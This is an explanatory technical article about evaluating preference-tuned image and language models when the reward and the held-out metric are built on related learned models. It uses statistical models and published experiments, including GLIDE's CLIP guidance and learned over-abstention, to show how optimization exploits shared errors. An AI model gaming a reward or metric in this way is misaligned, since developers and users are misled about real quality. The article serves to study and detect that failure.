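# Evaluating preference-tuned AI models when the reward and the evaluation metric share a learned model

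## Rewards, metrics and the models they are built on

Preference tuning means changing a generative model, or selecting among its outputs, to raise a learned score of human preference, called the reward. Developers tune image generators, translation systems and chatbots this way because running a model that predicts human judgments is faster and cheaper than asking people to judge every output. They then usually report a second score, the metric, to show that the tuning worked. Both scores stand in for the target quality, which is usually careful human judgment or some outcome for users.

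In a typical pipeline, described in *ROCM*, Shekhar and Zhang (2025) trained an image generator that makes a picture in eight steps. They used 4,000 text prompts and trained it to score higher on PickScore, a model that predicts which of two images a person would choose. They left PickScore out of their reported results "to avoid bias" and gave five other scores, including one from HPSv2, another model of human preference. On the scale used in their main results, the untuned generator scored 2.61 on HPSv2 and the best tuned version scored 2.95.

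If HPSv2 rises after a generator is tuned on PickScore, the pictures may have improved, or the two scores may share an error. Both scores come from the same pretrained neural network, which two research groups each adjusted to their own collection of human choices. Suppose that this network rates some kind of flawed picture too highly, and that neither adjustment corrected the fault. Tuning on PickScore then pushes the generator towards such pictures, and HPSv2 rises along with PickScore while the target quality stays the same or falls. The shared error is the part of the reward's error that the metric also makes. HPSv2 is a held-out metric here, meaning that the tuning did not use it, but a held-out metric can still share errors with the reward.

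### From matching captions to predicting preferences

An embedding is a list of numbers, often several hundred, that a neural network computes from an input. Training adjusts the network so that inputs with similar content get embeddings that point in similar directions. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

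CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, consists of two networks, one that embeds images and one that embeds text, in the same space. They trained it on 400 million pairs of images and texts from the internet by a contrastive method. The procedure takes a batch of pairs, computes the similarity of every caption to every image in the batch, and turns the similarities into probabilities. For caption i, the probability that image j is its partner is

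P(image j | caption i) = exp(cos(cᵢ, vⱼ)/τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(cᵢ, vₖ)/τ)

where c and v are the caption and image embeddings, the sum runs over all images in the batch, and τ is a learned constant that sets how sharply the probabilities differ. Training adjusts the weights so that the true partner's probability rises, and does the same in the other direction, from images to captions. CLIP therefore learns whatever features help to tell the right caption from the wrong ones. A feature that captions seldom mention, such as whether a hand has five fingers or six, gets little pressure from this kind of training.

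Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) found, in *CLIPScore*, that the similarity works well as an automatic grade for image captions, with no need for a human-written caption to compare against. The formula, as *Guiding Image Captioning Models Toward More Specific Captions* (2023) gives it, is

CLIPScore(c, v) = 2.5 × max(cos(c, v), 0)

The maximum sets negative cosines to zero and the factor 2.5 only rescales the result, so the score runs from 0 to 2.5. Image-generation researchers reverse its use, treating the user's prompt as the caption and grading the image against it. They also report the score on different scales, so 0.26 in one paper and 30 in another can mean much the same thing.

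CLIPScore measures whether a picture fits its prompt, which is not the same as whether people like it. To get at liking, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web application in which a user writes a prompt, sees two generated images, and picks one or declares a tie; a new image then replaces the loser. The version of the dataset that they used for training holds 583,747 such examples from 4,375 users. They fitted a scoring function to these choices with what is in substance the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model of paired comparisons. Each image gets a score s, and the probability that a person prefers image 1 to image 2 depends only on the difference:

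P(1 preferred to 2) = exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s₁ − s₂)))

If two images have equal scores, each has a 50% predicted chance of being chosen. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring image's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 raises it to 88%. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices probable, counting a tie as half a choice for each image. The fit uses only score differences between images for the same prompt, so the score has no natural zero, and a generator's average can be interpreted only by comparison with another generator's average on the same prompts.

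In PickScore, s is CLIP's similarity between prompt and image, multiplied by a learned constant. The Bradley-Terry formula is then CLIP's contrastive formula, except that it compares two images instead of a whole batch, and the correct answer is the image the user chose instead of the one paired with the text. Kirstain and colleagues adjusted CLIP only lightly, training a large CLIP model for 4,000 steps, which took less than an hour on eight processors. When they kept the rest of the batch in the comparison, which is closer to how CLIP was trained, accuracy on new prompts dropped from 70.5% to 65.2%. The untuned CLIP model scored 60.8%, random guessing 56.8% (ties earn partial credit), and human annotators who had not written the prompts 68.0%.

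Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, trained HPSv2 in nearly the same way as PickScore, with the same loss, number of steps (4,000) and batch size (128), but a slightly different learning rate. They updated only the last 20 layers of the image network and the last 11 of the text network, so the earlier layers are unchanged from the pretrained model. The pretrained model that a reward or metric is built on is called its backbone. PickScore and HPSv2 have the same backbone, ViT-H/14 from OpenCLIP, an open replication of CLIP.

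### Two ways to push a score up

Best-of-n selection does not change the generator. It draws n outputs for a prompt and keeps the one with the highest reward. Kirstain and colleagues did this with n = 100, using five random starting points and twenty wordings for each of a hundred prompts, and then asked people to compare the selected outputs. People preferred PickScore's selection to a single ordinary output 71.4% of the time, to the untuned CLIP model's selection 71.3% of the time, and to an aesthetics model's selection 85.1% of the time. These human judgments are good evidence that selecting on PickScore helped at n = 100. Kirstain and colleagues also used the untuned CLIP model to score how well the selections matched the text, and PickScore's selection scored higher than the aesthetics model's 90.5% of the time. This is weaker evidence because PickScore was trained starting from that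 same CLIP model.

The alternative is to train the generator's weights. The common objective, in the form that Fan, Wei and colleagues (2025) use in *Adaptive Divergence Regularized Policy Optimization for Fine-tuning Generative Models*, is to maximize

E[R(x, c)] − β · D(π, π_ref)

Here R is the reward for output x on prompt c, the expectation E averages over prompts and the generator's own outputs, and D measures how far the tuned generator π has moved from the original π_ref. A smaller β lets π move further from π_ref to increase the reward.

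Methods differ in how they optimize this objective. Shekhar and Zhang backpropagate the reward's gradient through the image and every generation step, which requires a differentiable reward. Reinforcement learning needs only the score. Wang, Zang and colleagues (2025), in *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation*, use their reward, UnifiedReward, to sort a generator's outputs into better and worse. They then train on the sorted pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the better output of each pair more likely relative to the worse one. Unlike best-of-n, which can only return something the generator might have produced anyway, training can lead the generator to produce images that it would practically never have made before, and that the people whose choices shaped the reward never saw.

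### Seven scores and where they come from

Researchers who build these scores generally offer them as both rewards and evaluation metrics, so the same few models appear in both roles. Kirstain and colleagues recommend PickScore for evaluating generators and also use it to select images. *HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) introduces the successor to HPSv2 and uses it both as an evaluation metric and as the reward in a scheme that picks the best generator for a prompt and then that generator's best image. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) mention both learning and evaluating in the full title of *ImageReward*.

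| Score | Backbone | Human judgments it learned from | Described by |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP | None; only image–text pairs | Hessel and colleagues |
| Aesthetic predictor | CLIP-L, with a small network on top | Ratings of photographs (AVA) and of generated images (Simulacra) | Kirstain and colleagues; Wu and colleagues |
| PickScore | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | Pick-a-Pic: 583,747 training examples from web users | Kirstain and colleagues |
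| HPSv2 | OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 | HPD v2: 798,090 choices by 57 hired annotators | Wu and colleagues |
| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 compared pairs, ranked by trained annotators | Xu and colleagues |
| HPSv3 | Qwen2-VL | HPDv3: 1.17 million comparisons | Ma and colleagues |
| UnifiedReward | A pretrained vision-language model | About 236,000 samples from existing image and video datasets | Wang and colleagues |

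Four of the seven scores are built on CLIP or its open replication. BLIP is another network trained on images and their captions, and Qwen2-VL is a large language model that also takes images as input.

### How a reward and a metric come to be related

Two models are related if they share weights, a backbone, training data, preference labels or a teacher. Shared weights are the closest tie. This tie is easy to notice when the metric is the reward itself, and many authors then omit or discount the score. It is harder to notice when two scores with different names use the same frozen network. The aesthetic predictor, for example, is a small network that takes CLIP's image embedding as input. If a developer tunes on a CLIPScore computed with that same CLIP model and then reports the aesthetic score, both scores depend on the same image embeddings. Fan and colleagues' diversity measure is tied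 to their reward in the same way, since the reward is a CLIP score and the measure is the average distance between the CLIP embeddings of several outputs.

Some models, such as PickScore and HPSv2, share a backbone but are trained on different preference data. Wu and colleagues tested both on human choices from HPD v2. The untuned OpenCLIP model predicted 65.1% of the choices, PickScore 79.8% and HPSv2 83.3%, while two people agreed with each other 78.1% of the time. PickScore came close to HPSv2 despite having learned from other people's choices, so both evidently capture something real about what people like in ordinary generated images. PickScore still gets about a fifth of the choices wrong, and HPSv2 about a sixth. Accuracy figures don't show how much those mistakes overlap, which is what matters for the pipeline described at the start.

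One plausible shared error is a bias toward attractive images that ignore part of the prompt. In the same test, the aesthetic predictor, which does not use the prompt, reached 76.8%, almost as good as one person predicting another's choices. Kirstain and colleagues examined cases where PickScore and the untuned CLIP model disagreed, and found that PickScore often scored the prettier image higher, sometimes even when it was less faithful to the prompt. The bias may come from the annotators as much as from the backbone, in which case a new backbone would not remove it.

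Models can also be related more distantly through pretraining, when different architectures learn from the same data or the same kind of task. BLIP and CLIP are different networks, but both learned by relating web images to their captions, so neither captures much of what captions leave out. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) points out that the collectors of LAION-2B, the two billion image–text pairs behind widely used OpenCLIP models, filtered them with the original CLIP. Those OpenCLIP models were therefore not trained on pairs that the original scored as poor matches. This makes the aesthetic predictor and HPSv2 related even though their weights differ. Generators can be related to these models too. Wu and colleagues note that the aesthetic predictor helped to clean the training data of Stable Diffusion, the open image generator used in much of this research.

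Reward and metric can also learn from the same preference labels. If two teams train entirely different networks on Pick-a-Pic, both scores reflect the habits of the same 4,375 users. The same happens when someone tunes a generator by DPO directly on the Pick-a-Pic pairs and then grades it with PickScore, even though no separate reward model is involved. The overlap is often partial. The evaluator ImageDoctor (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) learned from a subset of the Pick-a-Pic images that 27 annotators had rated again, so it shares images with PickScore but not labels. HPSv3 keeps the 103,700 prompts of HPD v2. Its 57,759 reference photographs are the top tenth of each category according to the aesthetic predictor, so a CLIP-based model influences HPSv3's scores even though HPSv3 has no CLIP backbone. Dataset names are an unreliable guide to overlap. UnifiedReward's training data include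 25,600 pairs from a "Human Preference Dataset", but the description (two images per prompt, each with a vote count, 700,000 votes in all) does not match HPD v2, where a single annotator ranked each training group.

Finally, one model may have been trained on the other's output. *Naïve PAINE* (Kim, Thai and colleagues, 2026) trains a small predictor to guess an image's PickScore before the image is generated, using only the prompt and the random noise the generator starts from. The training set had 5,000 prompts with 20 images each for every generator. At run time the predictor ranks 100 noises and the generator works only on the best, which avoids generating 100 images to keep one. The predictor is the reward here, and PickScore is among the metrics. ImageDoctor learned its scores from people, but it learned to explain them from reasoning texts written by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model.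 Anyone who tuned on ImageDoctor and then asked a Gemini model to judge the result would therefore be using a metric related to the reward.

The order from shared weights to shared teacher is based on how much of their construction the two models share, not on how much their errors overlap. A student trained only on its teacher's scores also learns the teacher's mistakes, so its errors could easily be closer to the teacher's than PickScore's are to HPSv2's.

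### How authors choose their evaluation scores

Papers from 2025 and 2026 mostly choose metrics by what they are meant to measure, and only sometimes by the model they are built on. In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) track eight metrics during training and group them by function: aesthetics and human preference, agreement between text and image, and both together. Three of the four metrics in the preference group (HPS, the aesthetic score and PickScore) are built on CLIP. The grouping suits the paper's purpose of seeing scores for one function rise while those for another fall. But it would mislead a reader who treated increases in those three preference scores as independent evidence.

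Shekhar and Zhang tuned separate generators on PickScore, HPSv2, CLIPScore and the aesthetic score, and graded each one on every metric except its own reward. This removes the same-weights problem, at least in its obvious form, but the rewards and these metrics still share a backbone. ImageReward provides better evidence because it is built on BLIP and was trained on different people's judgments. For the PickScore-tuned version with the best HPSv2 result, the ImageReward score rose from 0.023 to 0.513. Shekhar and Zhang also asked ten people to compare 300 pairs of images, and they preferred the new method's images. But the comparison was with an earlier tuning method that used the same reward, not with the untuned generator, so the result shows which method is better but little about how much of the rise in HPSv2 was real.

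Fan and colleagues are among the few to choose a metric because it is built on a different model from the reward. Their reward is a CLIP score, and they add a BLIP-based score "to mitigate architecture-specific biases". The idea is sound, and every score improved for their own method, but one of their baselines shows the limits of sorting metrics by architecture. Under that baseline, RAFT, the two scores for text-image match rose only slightly (CLIP from 29.27 to 29.35, the BLIP-based score from 0.501 to 0.512), while ImageReward, which is also built on BLIP, fell from 0.97 to 0.22. In this single row of one table, whether two scores moved together depended more on what they measure than on their backbone.

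Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their training target and metrics may share correlated biases, and that a large human study would be more conclusive but is too expensive. Instead they rely on agreement across "four independent, widely-adopted predictors": HPSv2, HPSv3, ImageReward and PickScore. These are less independent than the paper claims, because the reward was trained using PickScore, HPSv2 has the same backbone as PickScore, and HPSv3 reuses HPSv2's prompts. ImageReward is the least closely related, and its score rose over the standard generator for most combinations of generator and prompt set, for example from 57.94 to 80.86 on Pick-a-Pic prompts with SDXL. The method therefore has some support beyond the closely related metrics, though the four predictors amount to roughly one and a half independent checks.

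In medicine, a surrogate endpoint is a measurement that a clinical trial uses in place of the outcome that matters (the true endpoint), such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Statisticians validate a surrogate by comparing it with the true endpoint. The reward and the metric are both surrogates for the same target quality, so agreement between them does not provide that comparison. For an image generator, the comparison requires people to judge at least some of the pictures.

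## How optimization turns a shared error into a higher score

A small statistical model shows how much of a metric's rise after preference tuning can come from better outputs, and how much from an error that it shares with the reward. For an output that a generator produces in response to some prompt, write

R = Q + C + A

M = Q + C + B

where R is the reward, M the metric, Q the target quality, C the shared error, and A and B the two scores' own errors. All of these vary from one output to the next, and all are deviations from the average for that prompt, so they have mean zero. Assume for now that Q, C, A and B are independent and normally distributed, and that one more unit of quality adds one unit to both scores. If R is PickScore and M is HPSv2, C might be a bias toward attractive images, and A might be a habit of the Pick-a-Pic users that the HPD v2 annotators don't have.

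### What best-of-n does to each part

Best-of-n increases the expected value of R by mₙ times the standard deviation of R, where mₙ is the expected maximum of n independent standard normal variables. The value of mₙ is 1.03 for n = 4, 1.77 for n = 16 and 2.51 for n = 100, and for large n it grows roughly like √(2 log n).

Selection uses nothing but R, so any other quantity X changes only as far as R predicts it. For normal variables the prediction is a straight line with slope Cov(X, R)/Var(R). Multiplying this slope by the gain in R gives

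gain in X = mₙ · Cov(X, R) / √Var(R)

The covariance of R with itself is Var(Q) + Var(C) + Var(A), with M it is Var(Q) + Var(C), and with Q it is Var(Q). The reward's own error A therefore inflates the gain in R but not the gain in M, which is why evaluators use a held-out metric. The shared error C inflates both gains. The metric's own error B makes individual scores noisier but does not change the average gain.

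Take Var(Q) = 1 and Var(C) = Var(A) = Var(B) = 0.5. The expected gains, in standard deviations of quality, are:

| n | Reward R | Metric M | Quality Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.46 | 1.09 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 2.50 | 1.87 | 1.25 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 2.66 | 1.77 |

At n = 16, the reward rises by twice the true improvement and the metric by 1.5 times, so a third of the metric's gain is shared error. That fraction is the same at every n, but the gap between M and Q widens from 0.36 at n = 4 to 0.89 at n = 100. In this example, a higher M is still evidence of better outputs, but it overstates the improvement.

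### Why correlation with quality does not settle the matter

Developers usually validate a metric by checking how well it agrees with human judgments on a set of outputs. In the example, M has a correlation of 0.71 with quality. Another metric, M′ = Q + B′, shares no error with the reward but has a larger error of its own, with variance 1, so its correlation with quality is also 0.71. Collecting more human ratings would not distinguish the two metrics on this measure, yet under best-of-16 M′ gains 1.25, exactly the gain in quality, while M gains 1.87. The inflation depends only on the part of a metric's error that correlates with the reward, which can't be determined from the metric's correlation with quality because that relies on the total error.

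The difference shows up if the validation study includes the reward. M correlates with R at 0.75, and M′ correlates with R at 0.50. We would expect a correlation of 0.50 (0.71 × 0.71) between two scores that share only quality.

Metrics that are about equally accurate in validation can also move in opposite directions during tuning. Ba, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment*, tuned an image generator on a CLIP score alone and tracked three other scores. Two of these, ICT and HP, were almost equally accurate at predicting human choices between images (87.6% and 88.5%). After 400 steps, ICT had risen by 6.2% and HP had fallen by 4.4%. Ba and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between matching the prompt, which CLIP and ICT measure, and pleasing people. That explanation is reasonable, so the result does not prove a shared error. But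 validation accuracy alone would not have shown which way either metric would move.

Another problem is that validation studies often pool outputs from many prompts, while best-of-n only compares outputs for the same prompt. The gain formula implies that the share of the best possible gain captured by selection equals the correlation between R and Q within a prompt. In the example, that share is 71%, a gain of 1.25 compared with 1.77 from selecting on quality directly. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), a GPT-5 judge scored four candidate answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts. The judge's correlation with reference labels was 0.47 over the whole set but only 0.27 within prompts, because much of the pooled agreement was about which prompts tended to get good answers. Picking the answer the judge scored highest captured 21% of the possible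 gain, which is much closer to the within-prompt correlation than to the pooled one. The remaining shortfall may come from ties, which the normal model does not have. The judge used only about 20 distinct scores and gave both answers the same score in 67% of pairs.

### When the metric rises and quality falls

As long as the errors are independent of quality, selecting on R cannot lower Q on average. Suppose instead that the shared error tends to be large where quality is low. Then

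Cov(Q, R) = Var(Q) + Cov(Q, C)

Cov(M, R) = Var(Q) + Var(C) + 2 Cov(Q, C) = Var(Q + C)

Var(Q + C) is never negative, so M still rises, or stays the same if Q and C cancel exactly. Quality falls whenever Cov(Q, C) is below −Var(Q). This requires the shared error to vary more than quality does, because a covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations in magnitude. With Var(Q) = 1, Var(C) = 4, Cov(Q, C) = −1.5, and a separate error of variance 0.5 in each of R and M, best-of-16 raises R by 2.79 and M by 2.23 but lowers Q by 0.56.

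The covariance between M and Q is also Var(Q) + Cov(Q, C), so whenever selection lowers quality, M must be negatively related to quality among the candidates. In this example the correlation is −0.32. People who rated a sample of these candidates would find that the metric tends to give worse ones higher scores. So if M did well in validation, researchers must have validated it on outputs that differ from these candidates. Medical statisticians call a related reversal the surrogate paradox.

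Optimization itself can produce this difference. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) gives answer length as an example. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, a reward model learns to reward length, even past the point where more text helps. Researchers who validated a metric on answers of ordinary length would find a good correlation but wouldn't learn whether it holds for very long ones.

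Quality can also rise first and fall later if the relation between reward and quality changes as the reward increases. In the normal model, by contrast, each quantity only rises or only falls with n. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four courses that quality can take as selection gets stronger: a steady rise, a steady fall, a rise followed by a fall, and a fall followed by a rise. For best-of-n, these are the only possible courses if average quality, plotted against the reward, changes direction at most once.

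The normal model also fails when errors have heavy tails, meaning that very large values are common enough that a large sum usually owes its size to one huge term. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved a result for rewards whose error is independent of quality and has a much heavier tail. Among outputs whose reward exceeds a threshold, average quality returns to that of an unselected output as the threshold rises. The effect on the metric M depends on which error has the heavy tail. If it is A, M also falls back to its starting point, which exposes the problem. If it is C, M keeps rising with the reward R while the gain in quality disappears. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed, so this is probably not the usual failure in models like those. But they also expect the independence assumption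 to fail in practice, and without it light tails don't guarantee that a higher reward brings higher quality.

### Averaging several judges

If one judge can be wrong, it is natural to average several. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, work out how much this helps. Suppose that each of J judges gives a score equal to quality plus an error, that every error has variance σ², and that the average correlation between two judges' errors is ρ. The average score then has an error with variance

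σ² · (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

Independent errors would give σ²/J. Setting the two expressions equal gives the effective number of judges, meaning the number of independent judges whose average would be equally accurate:

J_eff = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

If the errors of any two judges have a positive correlation ρ, the judges are equivalent to fewer than 1/ρ independent ones, however many there are. In the running example, the reward's error C + A and the metric's error C + B have a correlation of 0.5. Four judges with this correlation are equivalent to 1.6 independent ones, and a thousand are equivalent to just under two.

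Suppose a developer averages so many reward models that their individual errors cancel out and the reward becomes Q + C. Under best-of-16, quality now rises by 1.44 instead of 1.25. But the shared error also rises more, by 0.72 instead of 0.62, because individual errors no longer affect which response is selected. A metric with the same shared error rises by 2.16, exactly as much as the reward, although a third of that increase is shared error rather than quality.

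Afrin and Shihab estimated an effective number of about 1.5 for a panel of four actual reward models. The estimate is rough because they measured quality with another learned judge. Random noise in that judge looks like an error the whole panel shares, which lowers the estimate, while errors the judge does share with the panel cancel out, which raises it. They propose a correction that uses two outside measurements of quality, but have confirmed it only in simulation. A different test used 120 school mathematics problems with exact answers, and a small generator made 32 attempts at each. Averaging five judges instead of using one raised the share of correct selections by 2.8 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. The generator was right only 3% of the time, so there were few correct answers for any judge to find.

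The number of candidates works against the number of judges. Let v be the variance of the averaged error, and assume that its tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's. Then for any positive λ, the expected largest error among n candidates is at most

(log n)/λ + λv/2

and choosing the best λ gives √(2v log n). The error of the selected output cannot exceed the largest error present, so the same bound applies to the amount by which its score overstates its quality (leaving aside any constant offset for the prompt). With four judges from the running example and n = 16, the bound is 1.86 and the actual expected overstatement 0.87. The bound is loose, then, but it gives an idea of the trade-off. Going from 16 candidates to 256 raises it by 41%. Adding judges lowers v, but never below ρσ².

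Afrin and Shihab prove that the judges' scores are not enough to determine the size of their shared error. If a function h of the output averages zero over the candidates, adding h to each output's quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged, along with every disagreement between judges. For example, if all judges give higher scores to answers with a confident tone, those answers may be better or the judges may share an error, and the scores would be the same in either case.

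The running example has the same ambiguity. From the scores alone, a researcher can estimate that R and M each have variance 2 and that their covariance is 1.5. These estimates fit Var(Q) = 1 and Var(C) = 0.5, but they fit Var(Q) = 1.5 and no shared error equally well. In the second case, the metric's entire 1.87 rise at n = 16 would be a real gain in quality. To choose between the two, the researcher needs an anchor, which is a measurement of quality that doesn't come from the related models, such as human ratings or an exact check of the answer. Agreement among the judges can't replace an anchor, because their expected disagreement, σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J, shrinks as their errors become more correlated.

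### The overoptimization curves

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of how quality changes as optimization increases. They needed far more ratings than they could afford from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters and called its score "gold". They used this model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. Then they optimized a language model against one of the smaller reward models, using best-of-n or reinforcement learning, and recorded the gold score as optimization proceeded.

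They measured the amount of optimization by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the optimized and the original generator give to the optimized generator's outputs, and averages the logarithm of their ratio. For best-of-n it is log n − (n − 1)/n, or 1.8 for n = 16. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score closely followed

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

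reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve rises to a peak at d = α/(2β) and is back at zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from results with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models and more training comparisons gave higher gold scores.

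The normal model accounts for the first term. For large n, both mₙ and d grow like the square root of log n, so all the gains it predicts are roughly proportional to d. It has no term like βd², which bends the curve down. Gao and colleagues derive essentially the same division of the gain between quality and independent noise, and note that under it the gold score would never fall. They attribute the observed fall mainly to outputs that no longer resemble the reward model's training data.

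However, the gold score also comes from a learned model, and the smaller models learned from that model's labels. This makes the gold score a metric related to the reward, so the published curves show M, not Q. Where the gold model was wrong about an answer, the smaller models were likely to learn the same mistake, and optimizing for it would have raised both scores. Quality as people judge it could therefore have peaked earlier than the gold score did. Gao and colleagues say that their setup leaves out the mismatch between labels and what people want, and they mention correlation between reward models as a reason the results might not carry over to real use.

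Later experiments made the shared error visible by varying how closely the scoring models were related. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) pretrained a language model five times from different random seeds and fine-tuned each version five times, which gave 25 reward models for each task and model size. These had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary validation data, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points, but their scores for best-of-n outputs differed much more. Models from the same pretraining run as the reward model scored its selections clearly higher than models from other runs did, even at 3 billion parameters, the largest size tested. This gap indicates how much shared error comes from the pretraining run alone. The total is probably larger, because errors from the common preference labels affect both groups of scores. Averaging reward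 models from different pretraining runs helped, but some faults remained because all the models had them. For example, summarizers tuned for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short.

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of preference data, but Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) supply one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They consider outputs whose quality is normally distributed with standard deviation σ. In the simplest case, N comparisons can raise expected quality by at most σ√(2 log(1 + 2N)), because they involve at most 2N outputs, and a method that knows nothing about the rest can do no better than pick the best of those. In their experiments, with 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score closely followed √(log N). For the smallest reward model, log N fitted almost as well, but growth in proportion to N or √N did not fit.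 The 500-fold increase in data over this range raises √(log N) by only 40%.

The gold score in this work comes from a reward model with 70 billion parameters, and Aouad and colleagues leave tests with human preferences to future work. The newest of these curves, like the first, therefore plots one learned score against another. Collecting more comparisons from the same source reduces the error from having too few, but it doesn't correct errors in the labels, which a metric trained on those labels would share.

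### Why training the weights reaches errors that selection does not

Suppose the original generator produces an output that exploits a shared error with probability p. Best-of-n draws n outputs, so the chance that at least one of them exploits the error is at most np. If the flaw occurs once in a million outputs, best-of-100 will return it at most once in 10,000 runs on average, even if the reward ranks it above everything else.

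Training has no such limit. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a language model gives almost every possible text some tiny probability, which training can raise. The usual training objective is the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model. Its exact solution multiplies the original probability of each output y by exp(R(y)/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Suppose that β is 0.1, all ordinary outputs have the same reward, and the one-in-a-million output scores 2 points higher. Its probability relative to the others then grows by a factor of e²⁰, or about 485 million, which makes it about 485 times as likely as all the others together.

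Training may never reach that solution, but it can move toward it in small steps. In reinforcement learning, each update changes the generator that produces the next batch, so the search moves steadily away from where it began. Methods that backpropagate the reward through the image, like Shekhar and Zhang's, do not need to find the flaw by chance, because the gradient indicates which changes to the image would raise the score. On outputs unlike any that annotators rated, the reward and the metric both extrapolate, and if they share a backbone, they extrapolate from the same features.

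Moving further from the original generator is not always worse. Wahi notes that a generator can move a long way in directions where the reward is accurate, and that a small change can be enough to exploit a reward error near the original generator. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, reinforcement learning moved the language model much further than best-of-n did for the same improvement, yet reached a higher peak gold score.

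Unlike selection, training also generalizes. Best-of-n scores every output with the reward itself, so its mistakes are the reward's mistakes. A trained model learns a pattern from the rewarded examples and applies it to new prompts, where it can take the pattern further than the reward would. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue and Vance, 2026) demonstrated this with language models that learned to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Another language model judged the answers. An accepted answer scored 1, a rejected one 0 and an abstention 0.5. To discourage guessing, Yue and Vance set the judge's threshold so high that it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. At that setting, the judge could assign a 96% probability that an answer was right and still reject it.

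The 750 training questions included twelve about capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia, that Llama-3.1-8B answered correctly, but the judge rejected eleven of its answers. After training, the model refused to name 98% of the former-state capitals it had known, on questions it had never trained on, though it still answered almost all questions about present-day capitals. When "I don't know" was blocked, it gave the right capital for 94% of those it had refused. To confirm that the verdicts on the twelve answers caused the refusals, Yue and Vance set those verdicts by hand and kept all the others fixed. Refusals rose from 31% when they accepted all twelve answers to 97% when they rejected all twelve. The trained Llama models also refused 62% to 95% of the former-state capitals that their own judge would have accepted.

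When a judge wrongly accepted a single answer, the model mostly memorized it for that question, and only about 9% of the effect carried over to new ones. The errors that spread were attached to a recognizable kind of question, and judges tend to share such errors. Yue and Vance replaced the single judge with an equally strict majority vote of five, which still rejected ten or eleven of the twelve answers. The two models they trained on this vote refused 85% and 95% of the questions about former-state capitals whose answers they had known. A second judge used as a metric here would probably have approved of these refusals. Overall accuracy and abstention rates did not reveal them either, because models trained with equally strict but random rejections gave up about as many answers, spread across all kinds of question. The experiments used small models answering short factual questions, and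 it is unknown whether the same thing happens in open-ended writing.

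## Evidence from image generation

### CLIP guidance and the CLIP score

Before learned preference scores existed, researchers at OpenAI ran into the problem with CLIP. Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues (2021), in *GLIDE*, built a text-to-image generator and compared two ways of making its pictures fit their captions. GLIDE is a diffusion model, which starts from random noise and removes some of it at each step until a picture remains. In CLIP guidance, a CLIP model scores the unfinished picture against the caption, and the procedure moves each step in the direction that raises the score:

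guided mean = μ + s · Σ · ∇(f(x) · g(c))

Here μ and Σ are the mean and variance that the generator predicts for the next step, f(x) and g(c) are CLIP's embeddings of the unfinished picture and the caption, ∇ is the gradient with respect to the picture, and s is the guidance strength. CLIP serves as the reward, although the generator's weights don't change.

Classifier-free guidance needs no second model. The generator predicts the noise ε once with the caption and once without it, and the procedure exaggerates the difference:

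guided ε = ε(x, no caption) + s · (ε(x, c) − ε(x, no caption))

Nichol and colleagues then evaluated both methods by CLIP score, using the public CLIP ViT-B/16. For guidance, they used a ViT-L model that they had trained themselves on noisy 64×64 images, with half of its main training data drawn from CLIP's original dataset. The two models had different weights and sizes but shared a training method and much of their data.

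On 64×64 images generated from captions in MS-COCO, a collection of captioned photographs, CLIP guidance raised the CLIP score much more than classifier-free guidance did. Nichol and colleagues suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples, pictures that score highly for reasons a person would not recognize. They asked people to compare pairs of images that a separate model had enlarged to 256×256. They reported the results as Elo ratings, in which a lead of D points predicts a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), with a tie counting as half a win.

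| Method | Match to caption | Photorealism |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 110.9 | 82.7 |
| CLIP guidance | 29.3 | −73.2 |
| No guidance | −106.2 | −88.6 |

The CLIP score is supposed to measure how well a picture matches its caption. On caption matching, classifier-free guidance would beat CLIP guidance about 62% of the time, even though CLIP guidance had the higher CLIP score. But CLIP guidance would beat no guidance about 69% of the time, so optimizing the CLIP score did make pictures fit their captions better. It barely improved photorealism, where CLIP guidance would beat no guidance 52% of the time.

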